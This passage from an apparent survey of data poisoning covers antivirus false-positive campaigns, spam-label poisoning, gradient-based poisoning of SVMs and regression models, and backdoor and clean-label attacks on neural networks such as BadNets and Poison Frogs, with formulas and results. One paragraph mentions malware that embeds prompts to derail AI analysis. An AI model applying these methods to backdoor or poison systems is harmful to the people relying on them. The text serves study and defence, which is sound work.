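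AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that his company had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. The waves stopped in early 2013, after AVG set up filters and improved its detection engine. Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions. Four companies gave similar accounts, which leaves little doubt that someone was carrying out such attacks. Antivirus companies discussed them privately at a conference in Berlin in October 2013 but could not establish who was responsible. Some suspected a competitor, and others suspected a well-resourced attacker who was learning how to keep malware from being noticed.

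In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of tricking rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks to punish companies that copied his software's detections. According to them, staff spent weeks or months studying rival products, added bad code to common programs and submitted the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast as targets but declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

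Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim in 2012. It described the 2010 test as a one-time experiment that it had made public. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack on Microsoft, and Microsoft's antimalware research director, Dennis Batchelder, had told his staff not to look for the culprit.

Two weeks later, Reuters published extracts from 2009 emails that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. In one, he wrote of wanting to "smack" AVG with false alarms. In another, he called an earlier operation of this kind against a Chinese competitor a success. The company replied that the emails might not be genuine. Reuters noted that the emails did not confirm that an attack on AVG had happened.

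Boris Sharov, the head of the rival Russian company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he doubted Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked anyone. He also questioned the timing of the allegations, which came as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening. Sharov said that Dr.Web had sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at once, and about half of all the products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web had never done so.

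Sharov also argued that a company that analyses every file itself "will never be fooled like this". The attack on Microsoft suggests otherwise, because its systems analysed the crafted files and still reached the wrong conclusion. Kaspersky Lab's 2010 experiment shows that the company understood the weakness, but so did anyone who had followed the public argument about it by then, so the experiment does not establish who was responsible. The case against the company rests on anonymous testimony and disputed emails, and the public evidence neither proves nor rules out the allegations.

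### Spam reports and mutated ransomware

Attackers can also supply false labels directly. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google, where Bursztein worked on abuse prevention, saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers wanted the filter to let spam through, unlike the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which made a filter block legitimate mail.

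Bursztein recommended limiting how much any one user or internet address could contribute to the training data. He also advised developers to run each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare their results before release, and to test the new classifier on a carefully checked "golden" dataset of attacks and normal content, which it would have to pass. He did not disclose how much spam, if any, the four attempts let through, so they are evidence that attackers try this method but not that it works.

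MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case that is harder to interpret. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to create many variants of one program and uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. All had the same compilation time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Several vendors labelled them as that ransomware family, although most of the variants would not run.

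MITRE titles the case "VirusTotal Poisoning" and states that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to identify the family. But MITRE cites no references, reports no change in any model's errors, and lists the person responsible as unknown. The case shows that broken files could enter a shared collection and acquire malware labels, but not that a detector performed worse as a result or that the uploader intended it to.

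### Why security products are exposed

Developers of malware detectors, unlike most developers of image classifiers, have to collect examples from people who want the detector to fail, because malware authors write the malicious ones. These authors decide what their programs contain beyond the harmful parts, and they can submit as many variants as they like. They can also submit altered versions of harmless programs, as someone did to Microsoft.

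The labels provide less protection than the number of antivirus engines suggests, because the engines do not make their mistakes independently. VirusTotal had 76 engines from 72 vendors according to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025), and researchers often treat the number that flag a file as a measure of confidence. *MalDICT* (2023) found 11 products that used the BitDefender engine to some degree, and others that belonged to the same company. The dataset in *MH-1M* (2025) comes in eight versions, which require between one and eight engines to flag a file before it counts as malware. If BitDefender wrongly flagged a harmless file and all 11 products repeated the mistake, the file would count as malware even in the strictest version.

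Some companies also adjust their verdicts to match others'. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues tracked how engines' labels changed. They scanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year, identified five groups of engines whose verdicts changed at similar times, and concluded that label copying was widespread, according to the summary in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022). An attacker may therefore need to mislead only one influential company.

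Batchelder and Jia gave the large volume of malware and its short life as the reasons for automation. A company that checks every new sample by hand to get better labels will release its update after much of the malware has already spread, but one that updates immediately must learn from files that nobody has examined. Companies still depend on outside data in 2026. Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else's database* (2026) presents lessons from GitHub's use of shared malware data to warn software developers about dangerous packages.

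Nobody can compile a complete list of harmless software, which would solve part of the problem. Sharov told KrebsOnSecurity that Dr.Web could never collect every clean file in the world. Businesses write programs that only their own staff use, and each update produces a new file. The 2012 attack on Kaspersky Lab took effect when the genuine programs changed.

### Small error rates and large numbers

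Security products check so many files that even a small rise in their error rate matters. Suppose customers of an antivirus product open a million clean files a day and it wrongly blocks 0.01% of them, or 100. If poisoning raises that rate to 0.1%, accuracy on clean files falls only from 99.99% to 99.9%, but the product now blocks 1,000 clean files a day, 900 more than before.

The developer could easily miss this change in a test. If the false-alarm rate is q, the chance that a random sample of n clean files produces no false alarm is (1 − q)^n. The table gives this chance for two sample sizes.

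| False-alarm rate | Blocked per million clean files | No false alarm in 1,000 test files | No false alarm in 10,000 test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

The poisoned product would get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 files more than a third of the time. With 10,000 files, the developer should expect about ten false alarms instead of one and would probably notice. This calculation assumes that errors are random, but poisoning concentrates them on programs that resemble the crafted files. If the test collection contains no such programs, making it larger may not help. In March 2013, just three wrong detections by Microsoft affected hundreds of thousands of people because many customers used the same software.

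Missed malware can do even more damage, since a single infected computer may give an intruder a way into a company's network. A company that makes its detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms will let more malware through, which is what many attackers want.

### What holds attackers back

Some attacks remain impractical despite structural weaknesses. An attacker has to get a file into the training data with the wrong label, and the file must resemble the attacker's real target in the features that the detector uses. These features are usually secret. Simulations by Suciu and colleagues showed that attackers who know only some of them often fail without realising it.

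Independent engines offer some protection, because a file crafted to mislead one may not mislead the others. Lists of known clean programs, often called allow lists, can prevent a product from blocking common software even if its classifier makes a mistake, though they work best for popular files that have not changed recently. Companies can also release an update to a small share of customers first and stop if complaints rise, which would have reduced the damage in an incident like Microsoft's.

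Human analysts can repair errors quickly once they know about them. Batchelder told Reuters that he needed about six hours to work out why Microsoft's software was blocking the printer code. Repairing a trained classifier can be harder than withdrawing a faulty signature, because the developer may have to find the poisoned examples and retrain the classifier. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted competitors' verdicts so readily.

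Attackers also have simpler methods than poisoning. Bursztein described underground services that let criminals test their files against antivirus software before using them, and others that disguise malicious documents. An attacker who can alter a file until the current detector misses it has little reason to spend months trying to influence a future version.

Recent incidents fit this explanation. In September 2026, the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 put a prompt about nuclear weapons into a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted analysis, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, described various techniques malware authors were developing to obstruct AI analysis tools. These are evasion attacks, not poisoning. There appears to be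 no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of someone poisoning a security product's training data.

The public record of earlier attacks is also thin. It is mostly companies' accounts of what happened to them, and few include the files or enough data for outsiders to check. The antivirus cases involve signatures and similarity matching more than trained classifiers, and the harm they document is false alarms. This may be partly because false alarms are easier to notice than missed malware. Customers complain when a product blocks their printer software, but if a detector has learned to ignore one family of malware, they have no reason to complain until someone finds the infection. Even then, the company may not trace the error to its training data.

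## Calculating the most damaging training examples, 2012 to 2019

The people who attacked Polygraph and SpamBayes studied each program and worked out by hand what would mislead it. Attacks designed this way rarely work on other programs. For example, an email full of dictionary words does nothing to an image classifier. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) took a more general approach in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They wrote the damage as a mathematical function of the poisoned example, then had a computer adjust the example until the damage stopped growing.

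### A problem inside a problem

Poison does its damage indirectly, because the attacker chooses examples but the victim's training algorithm turns them into a model. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, describe this as two linked problems. In slightly simplified notation:

Choose D_p to maximise A(D_val, θ*),
where θ* is the θ that minimises T(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

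D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the poison, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The second line is ordinary training, in which the victim picks the parameters with the lowest training loss T. In the first line, the attacker looks for the poison that maximizes the trained model's loss A on some clean data, D_val. Each time the attacker changes the poison, the parameters that solve the victim's problem change too.

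In an availability attack, D_val is a sample of ordinary data. In a targeted attack, the attacker can fill D_val with the chosen inputs, give them the desired wrong labels and minimise the loss rather than maximise it. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) did this in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* to make a classifier of handwritten digits mistake 8s for 3s. A poison rate below 4% raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

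The line y = wx from the first section shows how the two problems interact. Ten clean points lie at (1, 1), and the attacker adds one point with label −1 and any x they choose. Least squares then gives w = (10 − x)/(10 + x²), and the squared error on each clean point is (1 − w)².

| Attacker's x | Slope w | Error on clean points |
|---|---|---|
| −0.49 | 1.02 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
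| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20.5 | −0.02 | 1.05 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1.02 |

The damage is greatest at about x = 20.5. Points further out do slightly less harm, because a line needs only a very small negative slope to pass through (100, −1).

An attacker can find this peak by trying many values of x, but that is impractical for an image, which may have hundreds of pixels to adjust. Most attacks therefore use gradient ascent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change to each feature would affect the damage and takes a step in the direction that increases it fastest. This method can stop at a minor peak. With small steps, a point that starts at x = 1 moves out to 20.5, but one that starts at −0.3 gets stuck at −0.49, where it does almost no harm.

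To calculate the steepest direction, the attacker must know how the trained parameters respond to a change in the poison. Retraining the model for every pixel would take too long. For simple models there is a shortcut, because the slope of the training loss is zero at the best parameters and must still be zero after the poison moves. Differentiating that condition gives

dθ*/dx = −(∂²T/∂θ²)⁻¹ · ∂²T/∂θ∂x

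This equals −0.24 at x = 1 in the example, so moving the attacker's point from 1 to 1.1 should lower the slope by about 0.024. Refitting the line confirms this.

### One added digit

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the training points on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

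Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the training data and the algorithm and can add a point with any label. The attacker measures damage with the hinge loss, summed over a separate validation set:

Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Here y is the true label, either 1 or −1, and f(x) is the score that the poisoned SVM gives to example x. The loss is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. It grows steadily as an example moves from the edge of the margin towards the boundary and then further onto the wrong side.

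To attack an SVM that tells 7s from 1s, the attacker copies a real 7 and labels it as a 1. The attacker then retrains the SVM with this point included, calculates which pixel changes would most increase the validation loss, and adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction. The attacker repeats these three steps until the loss hardly rises any more.

The steps have to be small because the gradient formula holds only while every training point keeps its role, as a support vector or otherwise. The starting point also matters, because a poisoned example that moves too far onto the side matching its label stops being a support vector. It then has no effect on the boundary, which leaves the attacker no direction to move it in.

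Biggio and colleagues trained SVMs on 100 images of two digits and used 500 more for validation. They tested 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. In their example runs, one added image raised the error rate on test digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. The wrong label caused only part of the increase. Each attack began by flipping an image's label, and the error rose well above that starting level as the attack changed the pixels.

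These figures come from selected runs. When Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with different samples and more poisoned points, the error grew steadily with the poison rate but varied a lot from run to run. The training sets were also so small that one image was about 1% of the data.

In the final images, the lower part of the 7 had visibly straightened to look more like a 1, and the 4 had acquired a round blur that made it resemble a 0. Biggio and colleagues pointed out two further obstacles for an attacker, who often does not control the labels and may find it hard to build a real object with the calculated features. Any set of pixel values is an image, but a spammer with a list of word counts still has to work out what email to write.

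Some services let outsiders influence labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues gave the example of PDFRate, an online tool that checked PDF files for malware and let users confirm or reject its verdicts.

### Extending the method to neural networks

The shortcut for calculating the gradient becomes impractical for large models. With p parameters, inverting the matrix of second derivatives takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p², so doubling the number of parameters makes the inversion take eight times as long. The shortcut also requires training to have reached an exact minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks.

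Muñoz-González and colleagues instead ran training for a limited number of steps, then retraced those steps to work out how each update had depended on the poisoned example. They recalculated the earlier parameters on the way back rather than storing them all.

They tested the method on two security datasets. One contained 4,601 emails, each represented by which of 54 words it contained. The other contained 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and 549 harmless programs. Each model learned from 100 clean examples and up to 20 poisoned ones. On the email data, a poison rate of 15% raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the error of a small neural network to as much as 25%. On the ransomware data, the network was no more resistant than the linear classifiers.

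### Estimating the influence of one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, came to the same calculation while trying to explain a model's predictions by finding the training examples most responsible for them. They used influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

Suppose a model's parameters θ minimise its average loss over n training examples, and one example z receives a small extra weight ε. The parameters then change at the rate

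dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction of parameter change that makes the model fit z worse. The minus sign reverses this direction, so extra weight on z makes the model fit it better. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the training data. It measures how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in each direction, and dividing by it makes the shift small in directions where the loss rises quickly.

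The effect on the loss for some test example t follows from the chain rule:

−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive value means that extra weight on z makes the model worse at t. Removing z is equivalent to changing its weight by −1/n, so the formula can estimate the effect of removing any example without retraining. A related formula estimates the effect of changing the example's features, which lets an attacker choose the most harmful change. Koh and Liang noted that this is mathematically equivalent to the method Biggio and colleagues had used.

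The factor 1/n also means that a single example usually matters less in a larger dataset. All else being equal, an example shifts a model trained on 100,000 examples about a hundredth as much as it shifts a model trained on 1,000.

Koh and Liang attacked Inception, a large image classifier, after retraining only its final layer to distinguish dogs from fish. The training set had 1,800 images, and the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591 test images, they searched for changes to training images that would make the model misclassify it. The changes were too small to see, and the labels stayed correct.

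For 335 of the test images, or 57%, changing one training image was enough to cause a misclassification. Changing two images worked for 77%, and changing ten worked for all but one. In another test, a change to one training image made the model misclassify 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog. That training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the model's confidence was lower on it than on any other training image. Ambiguous examples are useful to an attacker because the model fits them poorly, which gives them a large gradient.

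Freezing the rest of the network probably made the attack easier, since the attacker had to affect only a simple classifier on top of fixed features. In pixels, the poisoned images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the features used by the final layer, they moved by about as much as that average distance. A defender who examined those features might therefore notice the poisoned images.

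Influence functions estimate small changes well but can badly underestimate large ones, as fitting the line y = wx shows. Suppose the training data contain ten clean points at (1, 1) and one of the sets of poisoned points below. The table shows how much the slope rises when the poisoned points are removed, alongside the formula's estimate of that rise.

| Poison removed | Estimated rise in slope | Actual rise in slope |
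|---|---|---|
| 1 point at (1, −1) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1 point at (10, −10) | 0.17 | 1.82 |
| 10 points at (1, −1) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The estimate for the distant point is too small by a factor of 11. That point supplies 91% of the resistance in H, so it appears to hold the line in place when it has in fact moved it. The third row shows a similar problem with groups. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, corrected for this and got estimates closer to the true effects in linear models. Koh and Liang's attack avoided much of the error by making small changes and retraining the model after each one.

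### Changing the relationship between variables

A classifier chooses between categories, whereas a regression model predicts a number. A linear regression model has a coefficient for each feature, which is how much the prediction changes when that feature changes by one unit. An attacker who changes the coefficients makes the model learn false relationships, for example between a patient's genes and the right dose of a drug.

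Jagielski and colleagues studied this with three public datasets. One covered 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the model predicted their dose from personal details, genes and other medicines. The other two were for predicting loan interest rates and house sale prices. They used 1,400 records from each dataset and tested poison rates from 4% to 20%.

Regression gives the attacker an extra choice, because the label can be any number in a range. Jagielski and colleagues usually started with copies of real records and moved each label to the opposite end of its range, so that a patient who needed a low dose appeared to need the highest one. They then used gradient ascent to adjust the features and, in most versions, the label, keeping all values within the range found in the real data.

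Adjusting the label made a large difference. For house prices at a 20% poison rate, an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers produced a mean squared error of 0.054. When the attacker also adjusted the label and measured damage on separate validation data, the error was 0.369. The strongest attack in the study raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times the clean model's. Because this measure squares each error, the typical error became about 12 times larger. The loan data were harder to damage, perhaps because a straight-line model already fitted them poorly.

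The next table shows how the attack changed warfarin doses at a 20% poison rate. Ridge and LASSO are common forms of linear regression that penalise large coefficients. Each figure is the smallest change among the given share of patients, relative to the clean model's dose.

| Share of patients | Ridge | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | At least 32% | At least 37% |
| 75% | At least 88% | At least 93% |
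| 50% | At least 151% | At least 139% |
| 10% | At least 460% | At least 359% |

With a poison rate of 8%, half the patients had their doses changed by at least 75%. A doctor would probably question many of these doses, and a hospital that tested the model on trusted records would see the errors immediately. But the attack was designed to maximise error, so the experiment does not show how much harm an attacker could do while keeping each dose change believable. A defence that Jagielski and colleagues proposed in the same paper reversed nearly all the damage.

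They also designed a much simpler attack that needs only the averages of the features and the correlations between them. The attacker generates fake records with the same averages and correlations, then moves each feature to the nearest end of its range. The attacker then queries the model and labels each record with the extreme value furthest from the model's prediction. This took at most about a tenth of a second, while gradient ascent took several minutes. The simple attack usually did less damage, but it beat the best optimised attack by 11% in one test on the loan data.

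### When the attacker cannot see the victim

One objection to these experiments is that real attackers rarely know the victim's training data, algorithm or parameters. Researchers have responded with surrogate models. The attacker calculates the best poison for the surrogate and hopes that it will transfer, or also work on the real model. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers who lack only the victim's data from those who also have to guess the algorithm.

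Poisoning attacks often work about as well when the attacker has no access to the training data. Jagielski and colleagues calculated poison from a substitute dataset, using the target model's algorithm and features, and compared the resulting error with that of the attack calculated from the real training data. The two were within 12% of each other in 9 of 12 comparisons. Results varied most on the house data, where the substitute attack caused 52% less error in one case and 78% more in another.

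Muñoz-González and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker knows the training data but not the algorithm. Poison calculated for one linear classifier worked almost as well on another and had a smaller but noticeable effect on a neural network. Poison calculated for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, removed both kinds of knowledge and looked for the reasons behind such differences. Their attacker knew the features but not the data or the type of classifier, and could not query the victim. For a small change of size ε to a poisoned example, they showed that the victim's loss rises by about

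ε · ‖g‖ · cos φ

Here g is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the poisoned example, ‖g‖ is its length, and φ is the angle between g and the gradient that the attacker calculated from the surrogate. If the two gradients point the same way, the attacker loses nothing by using a surrogate. At 60 degrees the attack has half the effect, and at 90 degrees almost none.

The formula suggests two ways transfer can fail. The victim may respond weakly to any poison, which makes ‖g‖ small. Stronger regularisation, the penalty on complicated rules, tends to have this effect. The surrogate may also be too different from the victim, which makes φ large. In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 clean training images and up to 125 poisoned ones, the best surrogates generally had about as much regularisation as the victim, a setting the attacker may have to guess.

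Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resisted the transferred poison well. Neural networks also resisted it well when it came from heavily regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggested that these flexible models can fit a few strange examples without changing their answers elsewhere. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, gave mostly similar results, but with only 300 training images it showed no clear difference between simple and complex surrogates.

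Sometimes an attack through a surrogate did more damage than one calculated directly on the victim. Gradient ascent on a complicated model can get stuck at a minor peak, like the one at x = −0.49 in the earlier example, and a smoother surrogate may lead the attacker past it. So a direct attack with full knowledge is not always a reliable measure of the worst possible damage.

In all of these tests the attacker knew every feature. Suciu and colleagues used StingRay, a targeted attack, on an Android malware detector and three other tasks. Their simulated attacks on the malware detector, described in the first section, mostly failed when the attacker did not know every feature. The features of security products are usually secret, so this result is probably a better guide to attacks on them than the successful transfers between digit classifiers. Demontis and colleagues also used Android malware,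 but only to test evasion.

Later researchers have continued to reduce how much the attacker must know. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) introduced another black-box attack on regression in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* and applied it to a medical task. They also found a defence that worked against the attack on 26 datasets.

Progress was slower for clustering, in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, Cinà (2023) noted that most attacks on clustering assumed the attacker had exact knowledge of the data and the algorithm. Cinà investigated an attack in which the attacker only needed to query the system, and added that it was still unclear which factors make poisoning effective.

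The web commenter that Graf and colleagues studied in 2026 could train a surrogate model on public text, but would have to guess what kind of model will learn from the comments.

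## Hidden triggers and correctly labelled poison, 2017 to 2021

Calculating the most damaging examples takes a great deal of computation when the model under attack is a large neural network. In a backdoor attack, the attacker can skip this calculation. They choose a trigger, add it to some training examples and give all of those examples the same label.

The attacker wants the trained model to answer ordinary inputs as a clean model would, so that the developer notices nothing, and to give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains the trigger.

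### How a model learns a trigger

Training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the labels. If a yellow sticker appears only in pictures labelled "speed limit", the sticker becomes strong evidence for that label. Ordinary pictures have no sticker, so the model can give the sticker a large weight without making new mistakes on them.

A small linear model shows this. Its output is ax + bs, where x is 1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed-limit sign, and s is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 otherwise. A positive output means "stop". The clean data contain 50 stop signs labelled 1 and 50 speed-limit signs labelled −1, all without stickers. The attacker adds stop signs with stickers, labelled −1.

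The weights a = 1 and b = −2 fit all these examples perfectly, even if the attacker adds only one example. But developers usually penalise large weights, which makes the attack harder. The table shows the result of minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of 10(a² + b²).

| Poisoned signs | Output for a plain stop sign | Output for a stop sign with a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
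| 1 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.83 | −0.04 |
| 20 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Nine poisoned signs are enough to change the answer when the sticker is present, and the model still classifies every plain sign correctly.

Collecting more clean data hardly helps. With n clean signs, the attacker needs more than 10n/(n + 20) poisoned ones. This is nine poisoned signs for 100 clean ones and only ten for a million, so the share of the data that must be poisoned falls from about 8% to 0.001%. The extra clean signs have no stickers, so they provide no evidence about what a sticker means. The attacker would need more poisoned examples if the developer increased the penalty in proportion to the data, or if clean pictures sometimes included the sticker with the correct label.

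The example gives the model a ready-made sticker feature. A neural network that receives only pixels must also learn to detect the trigger.

### An attacker who trains the model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a neural network. The customer specifies the network's structure and accepts the result only if it is accurate on a private set of test images. A dishonest company therefore cannot add a separate trigger detector to the network, and must find weights that both classify ordinary images accurately and detect the trigger.

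Their first trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that was dark in every clean image of a handwritten digit. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, they trained a network to mistake the first digit for the second when the pixel was bright. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks failed to give the chosen answer on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger.

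Gu and colleagues then attacked a network that recognised American traffic signs. They used three triggers the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The poisoned networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned network. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88% to 76%, which a customer might have noticed by checking each type of sign separately.

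The attack also worked on a real sign. Gu and colleagues put a yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

One of the traffic-sign networks contained three groups of neurons, the network's basic computing units, that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons kept some of their effect after the researchers retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 75% of clean signs correctly but only 62% of signs with the trigger. Before retraining, an attacker could multiply the weights leading into those neurons by 20, which lowered accuracy to 45% on signs with the trigger and 68% on clean signs.

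That last step is model poisoning. Gu and colleagues made the original backdoors by poisoning data, but they sometimes also had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work, which someone who only contributes data cannot do.

### An attacker who only supplies data

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker much less power. Their attacker adds a few images to a face-recognition system's training data without knowing the system's design or seeing the other training images. The attacker wants the system to identify an intruder as, for example, an employee who can enter a restricted area.

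The experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The simplest attack added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photo to the training data, labelled as someone else. In all ten repetitions, the system then misidentified every new noisy copy of the photo. This backdoor works only for pictures very similar to the original photo.

A more general backdoor uses a pattern that can be added to any face. One method blends the pattern into the whole image:

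αk + (1 − α)x

Here k is the pattern, x is the original photo and α is the pattern's opacity. The attacker can make the pattern faint in the training images, which someone might inspect, and stronger in the images used to attack the trained model. Another method adds a pair of glasses to the photo. The table shows results for several triggers.

| Trigger | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
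| Noisy copies of one photo | 5 | 100% |
| Random pattern | 115 | 97% |
| Cartoon cat | 115 | 83% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 57 | Above 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses | 57 | 7% |
| Medium black-framed glasses | 115 | 22% |

The random pattern had 20% opacity in training and 50% in use. When Chen and colleagues reduced its opacity in use to 10%, the success rate fell below 2%. The glasses had 20% opacity in training and full opacity in use. With 577 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with every type of glasses they tested. Clean accuracy stayed close to the original 97.8% in all the attacks in the table.

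The 57 poisoned images would have made up roughly a tenth of the pictures from which the system learned to recognise an average target, although they were only about 0.01% of all 600,000 images. They were all labelled with the same person's name, and the dataset contained an average of only about 470 images per person. Chen and colleagues also drew an equal number of images for each person during training.

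Real glasses gave mixed results. Five volunteers each posed in sunglasses and reading glasses from five angles. Poisoning with digitally edited images alone was not enough, so Chen and colleagues added 20 real photos of the four volunteers who were not being tested. With these photos and 20 edited images, sunglasses worked from every angle for two of the five volunteers. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses worked less well than sunglasses.

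All these attacks depend on training photos labelled with the wrong person's name. Chen and colleagues pictured the attacker as a dishonest member of the team that collects the data. Someone who compared the photos with the names could catch the attack, even without noticing the trigger.

### Moving an image inside the network

The worm attack in *Paragraph* succeeded with correctly labelled examples, as did Koh and Liang's small changes to pictures of dogs and fish. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced a simpler way to make such examples for neural networks. Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular input and has no control over the labels or that input.

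A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and the final layer uses these numbers to choose a class. Two images that look different can have almost the same representation. The attacker starts with a target t, such as a picture of a fish, and a base image b, such as a picture of a dog. They then look for the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

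where f(x) is the network's representation of x. The first term moves the new image towards the fish inside the network. The second keeps it looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. This method is called feature collision.

An honest person labels the new image as a dog. When the victim trains a model on it, the decision boundary moves to put the image on the dog side. The unaltered fish is in nearly the same place inside the network, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

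The attacker must know the network and its parameters but does not need the victim's training data. This is plausible when a developer downloads a public network and retrains only its last layer for a new task. Shafahi and colleagues tested this case on the dog and fish images that Koh and Liang had used. For each of the 1,099 targets they tried, one poisoned image was enough to cause the desired mistake. Accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Koh and Liang had succeeded on 57% of their targets by altering one image.

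The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that a 100% success rate was not generally possible.

A single poisoned image failed when the whole network was retrained. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and the attack was meant to make the network mistake an aeroplane for a frog. Retraining changed the earlier layers so that the two images no longer looked alike to the network. The poisoned frog moved back among the other frogs, while the aeroplane stayed where it was and the final boundary hardly moved.

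They made the attack work again by using 50 poisoned images based on different pictures and overlaying each with a faint copy of the target, which made it hard for the network to separate the target from all of them at once. The attack got the network to classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For aeroplanes and frogs, it succeeded 53% of the time on random targets and 70% on aeroplanes that were already hard for the network to classify. The overlay had an opacity of up to 30%, which was often hard to recognise in such small pictures but was a large change compared with those in later attacks.

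Another limitation was that the attacker had to know the network exactly. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) describes an attack, called convex polytope, designed to work on unseen networks. The attacker makes several poisoned images that surround the target in the network's internal representation. If the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs, with positive weights that add up to 1, then its score from a linear final layer is the same weighted average of their scores. A final layer that puts all the poisoned images on one side of its boundary must therefore put the target there too. No single poisoned image has to land almost exactly on the target, but the target must still lie between the poisoned images in the victim's network.

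### Copying the effect of a wrong label

Both methods work best when the network's representations hardly change during training. A developer who trains from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker cannot know what the representations will be. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the first successful clean-label attack in this setting. The attack simulates a few steps of the victim's training to see how the poison affects them, but doing so for many networks takes a lot of computation. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos, in this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own method took less than four hours.

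Geiping and colleagues used a method called gradient matching to poison training data without mislabelling it. An attacker who controlled the labels could make a network call a particular otter a Labrador by adding the otter picture to the training data with the label "Labrador". At each training step, that example would push the parameters in a direction that made the wrong answer more likely. A clean-label attacker cannot add the mislabelled picture, but can use gradient matching to alter real pictures of Labradors so that they push the parameters in a similar direction.

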